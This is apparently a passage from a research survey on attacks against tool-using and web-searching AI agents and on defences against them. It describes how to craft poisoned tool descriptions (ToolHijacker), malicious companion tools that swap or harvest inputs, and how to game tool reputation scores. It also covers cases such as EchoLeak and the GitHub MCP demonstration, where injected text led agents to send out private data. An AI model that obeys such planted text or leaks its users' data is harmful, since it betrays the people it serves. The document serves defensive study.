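Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted works only if its list of tools is trustworthy. The agent reads that list before it plans, and strangers write many of the entries. In the coolant pump case, if the dealer can get a tool into the list, he doesn't need to get a page into the search results.

### How an agent finds a tool

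With a few dozen tools, a developer can list them all in the context and let the model pick, but this stops working when there are thousands. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a test of tool use with 1,228 tools, compares three ways of offering them: the full list, only the tools for one field such as travel or finance, and the 20 tools whose descriptions are closest to a search query. The search can run once, on the user's request, or again at every step, so the choice between fixed delivery and agent-driven retrieval applies to tools as well as documents.

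Models make mistakes in choosing tools even without an attacker. A study by He and colleagues found that models confuse similar tools, overlook the inputs a tool needs, and struggle to infer the right tool from an indirect request. Tool descriptions are also often poor (one read only "Get price (symbol)"), so the researchers ran the tools and rewrote the descriptions based on the results.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a common standard for connecting tools to agents. A provider runs an MCP server, which gives the agent's software a list of tools and later carries out the calls. Developers no longer have to write a separate connection for every tool, but the provider's descriptions of its tools usually go straight into the model's context. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing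 that an MCP server can change a tool's description after the agent has approved it.

The agent therefore chooses a source using evidence that the source itself provides. In terms of Weitzman's boxes, each box's owner supplies the odds that the searcher uses to decide which box to open.

### One planted description

Shi and colleagues tested how far a provider can exploit this with an attack called ToolHijacker. They describe tool selection as two steps. For a request q and a catalogue D, a search first returns the k closest descriptions, and a model E then picks one:

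D_k = the k descriptions d in D with the highest Sim(q, d)

chosen tool = E(q, D_k)

A planted tool has to be retrieved and then selected, so its description has two parts. The first resembles users' requests, which gets the tool into the search results. The second makes the model choose it over the other results. The attacker can't see the victim's model, search tool, catalogue or requests, so they tune the wording on stand-ins.

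The experiment used two catalogues, MetaTool with 199 honest tools and ToolBench with 9,650. For each catalogue, the researchers chose seven tasks, planted one tool per task and tried 100 wordings of each request. An attack succeeded if the model selected the planted tool. These results are for the version of the attack that needs no access to any model's internals:

| Model | MetaTool: right tool, no attack | MetaTool: planted tool chosen | ToolBench: right tool, no attack | ToolBench: planted tool chosen |
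|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96.4% | 98.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9% | 92.4% | 97.3% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.7% | 96.4% | 89.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99.9% | 83.4% | 96.7% | 79.6% |

A follow-up test on one MetaTool task, using GPT-4o, shows how much the wording matters:

| Description of the planted tool | Search returned it | Model chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First part only | 100% | 5% |
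| Second part only | 65% | 63% |
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |

The model saw five tools at a time, so it would choose a tool no more attractive than the others about 20% of the time. It chose the planted tool less often than that when the description covered only the tool's function. When the description also included the second part, the model chose the tool almost every time, although the tool itself was the same.

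Cruder attacks that ordered the model to pick the planted tool succeeded between 0.4% and 32.1% of the time on MetaTool with GPT-4o, partly because the search seldom returned the tool. Defences against such orders did little to stop ToolHijacker. Two models trained to ignore commands in data still chose the planted tool in 99.7% and 96.7% of MetaTool runs. This is to be expected, since a model is supposed to use the description when it chooses a tool. A filter for unnatural-sounding text missed six of the seven planted descriptions in MetaTool and all seven in ToolBench.

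The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway. The prompt required the model to choose exactly one tool and didn't say who published each tool, so a cautious model couldn't refuse, prefer a known provider, or call two tools and compare the results. The experiment shows that wording can decide the choice when a model has no other basis for choosing.

### A tool that attaches itself to another

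A dishonest tool can insert itself before or after a legitimate one instead of competing with it. Li, Cui and colleagues describe this threat in *Les Dissonances*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, and call it cross-tool harvesting and polluting.

Their main example uses a genuine YouTube search tool that takes input in an unusual format, the search terms and the number of results separated by a comma. The attacker describes the malicious tool as a way to prepare that input. An agent searching YouTube therefore calls the malicious tool first, and that tool's server can swap the search terms before returning them, so that the genuine tool works correctly but runs the wrong search.

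In the pump case, the dealer could achieve trajectory hijacking without planting a page, by offering a tool that "converts part numbers to the register's format". The agent would send it CP-2207, get back CP-2290, and search the genuine register for that number.

The second danger is that a tool harvests information it doesn't need. The provider decides which inputs its tool requires, so it can ask for extra information, which the agent may fill in from earlier results. Li and colleagues list names, home addresses and medical searches among the data such tools could collect.

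Chord is a program that writes a malicious companion for a given tool, then runs an agent on suitable tasks to test the attack. Of 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents, at least 75% were open to this kind of insertion. Among those, harvesting worked against 72% and polluting against 68%, or roughly half of all 66 tools in each case. These are shares of tools, so they don't show how often an attack on any one tool would succeed. Four existing protections were ineffective, according to the paper.

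The attack works only if the developer has installed the malicious tool. Li and colleagues consider this realistic because developers often import tools in bundles, as LangChain's documentation recommends. Reading the tool's code before installing it may not help much, since the tool can load its description from the attacker's server and keep the harmful logic there.

Research on web research agents has largely ignored attackers who control a search service, tool server or sub-agent. Luo and colleagues found that none of the 34 studies at the centre of their review covered such attackers.

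### Judging tools by their record

An agent could rely on how a tool has performed instead of how its provider describes it. Chen and Liao (2026) do this in *RATED* for a catalogue of 5,172 real tools. They were concerned with reliability because more than half of the tools they collected had critical flaws, such as broken links or missing authentication.

RATED first finds the ten tools whose descriptions best match the request. It then ranks them by

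score = 0.75 · match + 0.15 · record + 0.10 · catalogue rating

The record is an estimate of how likely the tool is to work for this kind of request, plus a bonus for tools the system has seldom tried. After each call, the system records a 1 if the tool worked and a 0 if it returned an error or timed out. Older outcomes count for less, losing half their weight after about 14 further uses of the tool. The catalogue rating helps with tools that have no record yet.

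To test this, Chen and Liao simulated an outage that put 30% of the tools needed for the test out of action, and measured the next 3,000 requests:

| Method | Chose the right tool, and it worked | Chose a tool that was down |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM's search, an earlier method | 10.5% | 86.2% |
| RATED without the record of past calls | 78.7% | 19.4% |
| RATED | 82.1% | 2.9% |
| Dropping any tool after one failure | 80.2% | 1.9% |
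| Trying up to three tools per request | 82.9% | 19.1% |

The paper's headline comparison shows a fall from 86.2% to 2.9%, but RATED's use of the record accounts for only the last part, from 19.4% to 2.9%. Two very simple methods do about as well as RATED, one at avoiding broken tools and the other at completing requests. The test favours permanently dropping a tool, because broken tools never recover. It also accepts only one tool as right for each request, so switching to a good substitute earns no credit. The paper doesn't explain why RATED succeeds more than 80% of the time in this test, when it ranked the right tool first for only 51.6% of real queries in a separate test without outages.

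A dishonest provider could easily game this record. Chen and Liao simulated only outages, and their system counts a call as a success if it returns something. The dealer's recall lookup, which always returns "no recall" within a fraction of a second, would earn a perfect record and score higher than an honest register that sometimes times out. The bonus for unfamiliar tools would help the dealer get his first few calls, and if his tool acquired a bad record, he could register it again under another name.

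The catalogue rating is even easier to influence. Half of it measures how well the tool's name matches its description, a fifth depends on the length of the description and tags, and the rest depends on which platform lists the tool. The provider normally writes the name, description and tags.

A record of *correct* answers would be harder to fake, but someone would have to find out whether each answer was right. For a recall, that might take months. A provider could also answer honestly until it had a good record and then lie only when it mattered.

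### Offering fewer tools

Another approach, *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), limits what a badly chosen tool can do by restricting which tools the agent can use at each step.

Before deployment, AgenTRIM finds the tools in the agent's code, has the agent call each one in a controlled setting, and writes new descriptions based on what happens. This should remove persuasive wording like ToolHijacker's, and the paper reports that the method withstood attacks made through tool descriptions. Across 500 test agents, it found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist, but the agents' tools all came from a pool of only 20. A tool could still behave well during the check and badly afterwards, which is easy to arrange if the provider controls the server.

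AgenTRIM also labels each tool. By default, tools that only read information are low-risk, while those that make lasting changes, such as sending money, are high-risk. During a task, the agent proposes a set of calls, and the software decides which tools to make available:

| Tools the agent proposes | Tools it gets for that step |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk | All the low-risk tools |
| Only high-risk | Only the ones it proposed |
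| A mixture | All the low-risk tools, with the high-risk calls put off until later |

A second model must then approve each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task so far, but not the agent's reasoning.

Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions with injected instructions. In one case, a file told the agent to send money to the attacker. An unprotected agent sent it, while AgenTRIM withheld the payment tool. The paper reports substantially fewer successful attacks with little loss in ordinary performance, though tasks took about 1.85 times as long.

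The restriction partly depends on the agent it is meant to restrain. If injected text persuades an agent to propose only a payment, the payment tool becomes available, and the second model has to reject the payment. That model's summary draws on the results of earlier calls, so an attacker's text might also influence the approval.

AgenTRIM would do little for the repair firm. Every lookup in the pump case is read-only, so with the default labels the dealer's false recall lookup would remain available throughout. A read-only tool can also cause harm through the query the agent has to send it.

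### What the queries give away

Someone who sees an agent's searches can learn about its user. Luo and colleagues count search providers and people monitoring network traffic among the possible attackers. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such an observer could infer, using 1,001 tasks built on documents from three fictional companies and a fixed collection of web pages.

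Each task is a chain of questions in which one answer leads to the next. In one example, the agent first needs to know how much traffic grew at a retailer called Lee's Market in 2020. The answer, 15%, is in a private file. The next question is about something on the web that also involves 15%. The agent makes two web searches about the retailer's traffic and then one that includes "15%". None of these searches reveals much by itself, but an observer who sees all three can guess that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%, which is an example of the mosaic effect.

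The observer in the experiment was a language model that saw only the web queries, in order. It tried to work out what the agent was researching, answer specific questions about the private documents, and state facts about the company without any prompting. Gurung and colleagues counted a privacy leak if any of its answers or statements fully or partly matched a private fact. They ran the main comparison on a small model, Qwen3-4B:

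| Version of the agent | Whole chain answered correctly | Runs with a privacy leak | Web queries per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Untrained, with a privacy warning in the prompt | 44.5% | 25.5% | 3.2 |
| Trained only to find the right documents | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for that and for privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training the agent only for the task made it better at the task, but it also leaked more private information. It sent almost twice as many queries, which gave the observer more to analyze, and its reward did not discourage it from including private details.

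However, a more capable agent can leak less. Among six models without this training, Gemma4-31B was the most accurate, getting 63.6% of chains right, and leaked the least, in 9.7% of runs. Chroma Context-1 was the least accurate, at 15.2%, and leaked in 19.1% of runs. So leakage seems to depend on how an agent writes its queries.

### Training an agent to be discreet

Privacy training has to penalise the particular queries that give something away. Gurung and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability P that a set of queries leaks a private fact. Each time the agent sends a batch of queries w, two penalties are possible:

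direct = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

W is the new batch of queries together with recent earlier ones. The agent's reward falls by the larger of the two penalties. Suppose the new batch has a 0.3 chance of leaking by itself, the earlier queries have a 0.4 chance, and together they have a 0.8 chance. The direct penalty is zero, but the mosaic penalty is 0.3, so the agent is still penalized for what the new batch reveals in combination with the earlier queries. With the direct penalty alone, leakage was 15.1%, compared with 6.5% for the full method.

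After training, the agent still searched the web for what it needed but included identifying details less often. The share of its web queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that included a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

The agent trained for privacy was slightly less accurate than the one trained only for the task, answering 1.2 percentage points fewer chains correctly. It also searched the private documents more often, 7.8 times per chain against 5.5. Two other small models were more accurate with privacy training than with task training alone. Preparing the classifier probably took the most effort, since it required 26,734 labelled examples.

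Software can also reduce leakage without any training by removing the company's name, and other names and figures that the agent has seen in private files, from each web query before it goes out. With the untrained model, this cut leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% without reducing accuracy. Combined with privacy training, it cut leakage to 2.0%, with 57.5% of chains correct.

These methods hide facts better than the subject of the research. When Claude Opus 4.7 acted as the observer on 100 of the chains, it found a privacy leak in 14.3% of the privacy-trained agent's runs but worked out the research questions in 75.7%. For a firm looking into a takeover or a faulty product, the subject may be the most sensitive information.

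The leak rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use. Gurung and colleagues selected questions likely to make an agent put private details into its searches, and the observer saw every web query from a single task with no other traffic mixed in. But an observer may also be able to use the queries to improve an attack, since KidnapRAG's planted documents worked better against one of its target models when the attacker could see the agent's searches.

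### Sending fewer tailored queries

Fixed-order delivery avoids some of this exposure. Plain RAG sends one query, the user's question, so nothing retrieved from a private file can end up in a later search. The question may still reveal a lot, for example if it names the company and the project.

In exchange, a fixed-order system cannot answer questions that need a private answer to find a public one. *MosaicLeaks* doesn't test a fixed-order system, but one of its agents comes close to showing the trade-off. Before training, the small model Gemma-3-4B averaged 0.3 web queries per chain, leaked in 0.7% of runs and got 8.0% of the web questions right. After privacy training, it averaged 5.3 queries per chain, leaked in 3.7% of runs and got 28.6% right.

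In the pump case, if the firm searches the recall register for CP-2207, the register's operator learns which pump the firm probably owns. The dealer learns which customer is worried if the firm sends the same number to his lookup tool, and he can adjust his answer. The firm could avoid both by downloading the whole register every night and searching its own copy, which reveals only that it uses the register. This works if the register is small enough to copy and a day's delay doesn't matter. But to follow a lead outside the copy, such as a notice that the part has a new number, the firm would still have to wait or send a query.

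## Deployed systems and reported incidents

In the experiments, researchers provided a hostile page or tool and usually made sure the agent could reach it. An agent in ordinary use might go for months without encountering one. Its risk depends on what hostile material strangers have published, how often agents read it, and how often the attacks succeed. There is decent evidence about what has been published, but very little about how often the attacks succeed.

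### Instructions on live web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and reviewed the 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages.

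That is about eight pages in a million. If an agent opened 100 of these pages at random, its chance of meeting at least one injection would be

1 − (1 − 9,676 / 1,200,000,000)^100 ≈ 0.08%

or about one run in 1,240. Agents don't open pages at random, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, but some kinds of site, including job boards and shops, had raised rates even when they were popular.

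The count is a minimum because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages, the archive leaves out much of what is behind a login, and a site can show an injection only to AI agents. The search also wasn't designed to find false claims, so it would not have matched the dealer's page about CP-2290, which contains no command. In Chen and colleagues' SearchGEO experiments, such pages misled agents far more often than hidden instructions did.

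To study the injections in more detail, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 that they found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. About 88% were invisible to human visitors. Half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. Others were in code comments, or in text too small or faint to read. Another 236 were visible, and most of the rest had disappeared by the time the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026.

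The researchers also sorted the injections by their apparent aim. Some had more than one:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detect bots, for example by getting an AI to include a telltale word | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
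| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

Many of these injections look like attempts by site owners to keep AI systems away or to spoil what they collect. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to someone else's site, such as employers posting job advertisements, and only 1.8% came from visitors' comments. So the scan found few cases of an outsider adding commands to a page that agents already read, although an outsider could instead add an ordinary-looking claim, as in the WARP attack.

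A few injections tried to influence an agent's choice of sources. One site had text on 540 pages declaring each page the authoritative source on its subject, with a warning to agents not to trust any other source. Another had instructions on 359 pages for agents to send their users to a different site.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections work by having 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different ones, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text, 1.1% when given its HTML code, and 0.2% when given the server's full response. The code can reveal that a piece of text is hidden, which probably helps a model to ignore it. But the longer formats also caused models to produce no usable answer in 20.3% and 25.8% of runs, respectively, which partly explains their low rates.

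Small models followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text. The closed commercial models followed injections in 5 of 800 runs across all formats, or 0.6%. The plain-text rates may be too low, because extracting a page's text drops its headers and comments, so some injections may never have reached the model. The test is also weak evidence about harm, because a model that only writes summaries can't send an email or open a private file.

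Google described a similar scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It found pranks, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away and some harmless guidance for AI summaries. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google saw few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

Google also reports that malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and it expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated. But the post doesn't give the initial number of malicious pages, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

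### The sources that answer engines cite

To plant a false claim, an attacker must publish it somewhere agents will read it. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) examined the sources behind the answers of three commercial models with web search: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked 280 questions about the policies of US and Japanese political parties, five times each.

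They classified each cited source by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. Low-barrier sources, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs, require at most registration. News organisations and companies have a medium barrier, because somebody edits what they publish, and universities and governments have a high one. They put the official sites of political parties in separate categories.

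The paper's introduction says that low-barrier sources made up approximately 30% of citations, but this was Gemini's figure for the American questions, and GPT-5's was far lower. Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, repeated the exercise in May 2026 with new questions and a newer Gemini model. The low-barrier shares in the two studies were:

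| Model | US questions, 2025 | US questions, 2026 | Japanese questions, 2025 | Japanese questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | under 8% | 0.1% or less | 7.2% | 0.1% or less |
| Gemini Flash | 30.9% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 17.2% |

The "under 8%" figure for GPT-5 is what remains after subtracting its other reported categories, so the true figure may be lower. The fall between the two years is hard to interpret because the questions and the Gemini model changed. The gap between the companies is more convincing, and it is consistent with the WARP study, in which Gemini Deep Research cited publicly editable sites much more often than OpenAI Deep Research did.

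Outsiders can't edit every low-barrier source. Anyone can add a comment to a Reddit thread, but only the owner can change a personal blog, so an attacker would have to start another one and get it found. A citation doesn't show how much a source influenced the answer. In the 2025 study, answers tended to match the wording of low-barrier sources less closely than that of official sites. Neither study looked for malicious content or tried to plant any.

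In the 2026 study, Mochizuki and colleagues also compared the citations with the top ten results from Brave Search to see whether the search engine or the model was responsible for the pattern. For questions about the Republican Party, official party pages made up a very small share of both Claude's citations and the search results, and the two shares differed by only 0.3 percentage points on average. The researchers conclude that the search function shapes the exposure more than the model's preferences do.

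That may be true of Claude on those questions, but it fits GPT-5 less well. GPT-5's share of official pages differed from the share in the search results by an average of 22 to 50 points, depending on the country and the party. GPT-5 may be choosing differently among similar results, or it may be getting quite different ones. The companies don't disclose which search engines they use, so Brave's results are only a stand-in for the ones the models received.

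Telling the models about the user's political knowledge and views barely changed the kinds of sources they cited. An attacker therefore wouldn't need to know much about the user to guess where a model would look.

### Registries of tools and skills

Agents also get tools from public registries. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security, which sells software security products, analysed 542,207 components between July and October 2026. Some were ordinary JavaScript and Python packages from npm and PyPI, and the others were MCP servers and agent skills. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

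Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injections or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% ran code as soon as someone installed or loaded them. Among the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injections or poisoned descriptions, none ran code when installed or loaded, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

These percentages are shares of the items Ox flagged, not of all the tools available. If Ox had flagged 100 servers out of 10,000, for example, 22% would be 22 servers, or about 0.2% of the total. The magazine doesn't report how many items Ox flagged, so developers can't use the figures to estimate the chance of picking a bad tool. The figures do suggest that a scanner looking only for malicious code would miss many bad skills, since the harmful part is often plain English.

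Ox also reports that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders can't verify the code before using a tool. It says 82% were malicious in the first version it saw, so there was no clean version for comparison. These figures too probably describe only the flagged servers.

The security company Straiker classified about 5% of the skills it analysed on ClawHub, a public marketplace for agent skills, as overtly malicious or in a dangerous grey area. Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* reports that another company, Snyk, scanned 3,984 skills in February 2026 and confirmed that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. Obot also mentions "1,467 malicious payloads" in the same scan. Most of these were probably weaknesses and not attacks, because 1,467 is 37% of the skills scanned, close to the 36% that Obot gives as the rate of flaws.

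The share of listed skills that are malicious doesn't measure how often malicious skills are used. A malicious skill does no harm if nobody installs it, and one popular malicious skill could do more damage than many obscure ones.

### An email that Copilot retrieved

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In 2025, the security company Aim found a way to steal information from it by sending an employee a single email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the company's own account.

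When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's retrieval system could add the email to the model's context as a relevant source, alongside confidential documents. The model then followed the instructions in the email and wrote its answer in a form that made the employee's software send some of the confidential information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past several safeguards, including Microsoft's detector for prompt injection. Ravia notes that the email's text could pass for instructions to the employee, which makes such an email hard to recognise as an attack.

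The retrieval system chose the harmful content, but the sender could influence that choice. Aim's researchers wrote their email to match questions on many subjects. The employee had only asked a normal question, and Ravia said the team knew of no setting the organisation's administrators could have used to prevent the attack. Limiting Copilot to one search would not have helped, because one search was enough to retrieve the email. The attack was dangerous because Copilot put a stranger's text and private documents in the same context, and its answer could carry data out.

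According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything, and both companies published details on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations. This reduces the risk, but Copilot may then ignore a useful email from a supplier.

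EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has no known victims. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but there was no evidence of malicious use. Ravia goes further, writing that Microsoft had confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that it worked on a widely used product, but only the researchers who found it are known to have used it.

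### An issue that the agent opened

GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories. Anyone can post an issue, normally a bug report or a request, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an issue could make an agent leak the contents of private repositories.

Researchers connected Claude 4 Opus to an account through GitHub's official MCP server and asked it to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained planted instructions. After reading it, the agent opened the account's private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the account owner's plan to move to South America, and his salary.

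The user chose the repository, and the agent opened the issue while carrying out the user's request. A fixed program that loaded every open issue into the context would have exposed the model to the same text. The agent's freedom mattered more afterwards, when it chose to open private repositories unrelated to the request. This is trajectory hijacking with real tools, all of which worked as their developers intended. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the danger to combining private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a means of sending data out.

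The attack was also a demonstration, using repositories that Invariant's researchers had set up themselves, so no outsider lost any data. The researchers say the server's code has no bug for GitHub to fix and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone, because the weakness lies in how the parts of the whole agent system are combined. Invariant sells software that protects against such attacks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning seems sound.

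Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, asks the user to approve each tool call by default, which would have given a careful user several chances to stop the leak. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow" instead. GitHub doesn't seem to have responded publicly. Arora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, looked for an official response but found none, and says a report reproducing the problem in August 2025 also went unanswered. Arora is promoting a security tool, so this is weak evidence.

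### Skills that attackers published

Real attackers ran a campaign called ClawHavoc in early 2026. Obot reports that the campaign poisoned 1,184 skills on ClawHub and that the security team Antiy CERT documented it. This appears to be the campaign of disguised add-ons that Qu and colleagues cite.

In this case, whoever installed the skill chose the harmful content. That could be a person browsing the marketplace or an agent allowed to add its own skills. Either would have had to rely on a name and description that the attacker wrote, and ToolHijacker exploits the same weakness.

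ClawHavoc is better evidence of hostile intent than EchoLeak or the GitHub demonstration, but there is much less public information about its effects. The number of poisoned skills doesn't show how many people installed one or what they lost. There is also reason to treat that number with some caution, because Obot is a vendor summarising someone else's work and uses Snyk's figures confusingly.

### Attempts without a success rate

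None of these cases shows how often attacks succeed. Before the fix, Copilot may have processed and ignored thousands of emails like Aim's, or it may never have received another one. Published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers usually write about attacks that worked and thieves have no reason to publish theirs. Victims may also not notice an attack. Aim's email, for example, could stop Copilot from citing it as a source.

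The web scans count what people have planted, but not how many agents read or obeyed it. Khodayari and colleagues' test partly fills this gap, but only for models writing summaries.

In a controlled attack on a commercial product, researchers could count both attempts and successes. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found none that planted a page and followed its effect through to the finished report of a commercial deep research product. The review excluded vendor blogs and news reports, so it would have missed a test that a company described only on its blog. Companies may also run tests that they never publish.

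Testing attacks on the live web is difficult partly because a false page can mislead people who have nothing to do with the experiment. Zhang and colleagues kept the WARP attack in a simulation for this reason. Invariant Labs avoided the problem by attacking its own account, but that doesn't work for a product that researches the open web, because other people can read the same pages.

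## Tests of designs that limit what untrusted content can decide

In the EchoLeak and GitHub demonstrations, the model that read a stranger's text also decided what to do next with private files. Several designs separate those two jobs, so that untrusted text can supply a value, such as a part number, but can't determine which tool the agent calls. They go further than AgenTRIM, which narrows the list of tools at each step, by restricting which model may read a page. These designs don't depend on anyone recognising an injected instruction, because the model that reads it can't act on it.

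### A planner that never reads the page

Willison proposed a simple version in 2023, known as the dual-model pattern. A planner model can call tools but receives only trusted text, while a second model, the quarantined reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how software connects the two by storing tool results in variables and showing the planner only the variables' names.

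In the coolant pump case, it could work like this:

1. The planner reads the firm's question and searches the contracts. Software stores the result as `contract`.
2. The planner asks the reader for the pump's full name, and software stores the answer as `name`.
3. The planner searches the supplier's catalogue for whatever `name` contains, and has the reader extract the part number as `part`.
4. The planner searches the recall register for `part`.

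The planner sends "CP-2207" to the register without reading it. If one of the pages contains an instruction to email the contract to an outside address, the reader might try to follow it, but the reader can't send email, and the planner never receives the instruction.

However, the reader can still return a false value. If the user also wants the result sent to an address in the delivery note, an attacker who can edit the note could change the address. The agent would still call the correct tool, but the result would go to someone the user didn't intend. *CaMeLoT* (2026) says that a later design, CaMeL, closes this gap.

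### A plan written as a program

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, the planner writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before any untrusted text arrives. For the pump, the program might look like this:

```
contract = search_contracts("coolant pump")
name     = reader("full name of the pump", contract)
page     = search_catalogue(name)
part     = reader("part number", page)
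notice   = search_register(part)
delivery = search_delivery_notes(name)
answer   = reader("does the recall cover this pump?", notice, delivery)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool, its inputs and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy could deny emails to any address that came from an untrusted file.

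In the pump example, whether the lookup can finish depends on the policies. `name` comes from a private contract, so perhaps only the firm's staff may read it, but the third line sends it to the supplier's website. Unless the user approved the call, a strict policy would deny it and end the lookup.

A policy could also help against the dealer. If the program searched the web for new part numbers, a policy could allow only those from the manufacturer's site. But somebody would have to write that rule in advance, and Qu and colleagues point out that writing policies for each tool becomes impractical when there are many third-party tools.

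### Labels and hidden variables

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop, in which the planner chooses one call at a time. It relies on information-flow control, an older security technique in which software labels data and carries the labels along as the data moves. One label records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When a value z comes from x and y, it gets the combined label

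ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ takes the more restrictive of the two. Anything that draws on untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read x, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read y, then only Bob and Cara may read z.

When part of a tool's result is less trusted than the planner's context, FIDES hides that part in a variable and leaves the rest visible. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. The planner can also read the contents itself, but from then on its whole context counts as untrusted.

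The software checks each tool call against two kinds of policy. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the planner chose it in a trusted context. It may instead allow a call that sends data out if every recipient is permitted to read the data.

FIDES also lets a page influence the plan slightly. The planner can require the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list. A yes or no carries one bit and a choice from eight options carries three, which is too little to hold an injected instruction. A policy can therefore allow the planner to see the answer and still take consequential actions. For the pump, the planner could ask, "Does any page say this part has a new number?" and run another search if the answer is yes, though the dealer could still make that answer false.

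### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test AgenTRIM, simulates a bank, a travel service, a Slack workspace and an office suite. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on it with GPT-4o. The table below shows the percentage of tasks completed with no attack, and the last column is the unweighted average across the four environments.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
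|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. This comparison fairly measures what the hidden variables add, but a developer who switched from an unprotected agent to FIDES would see completed tasks fall from 84% to 50%. The gap is smaller under attack, when the unprotected agent averages 72% and FIDES still averages 50%.

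Some of the loss comes from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES rose from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. Current models would probably do better. Other losses come from the design of FIDES. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment even when the file is legitimate.

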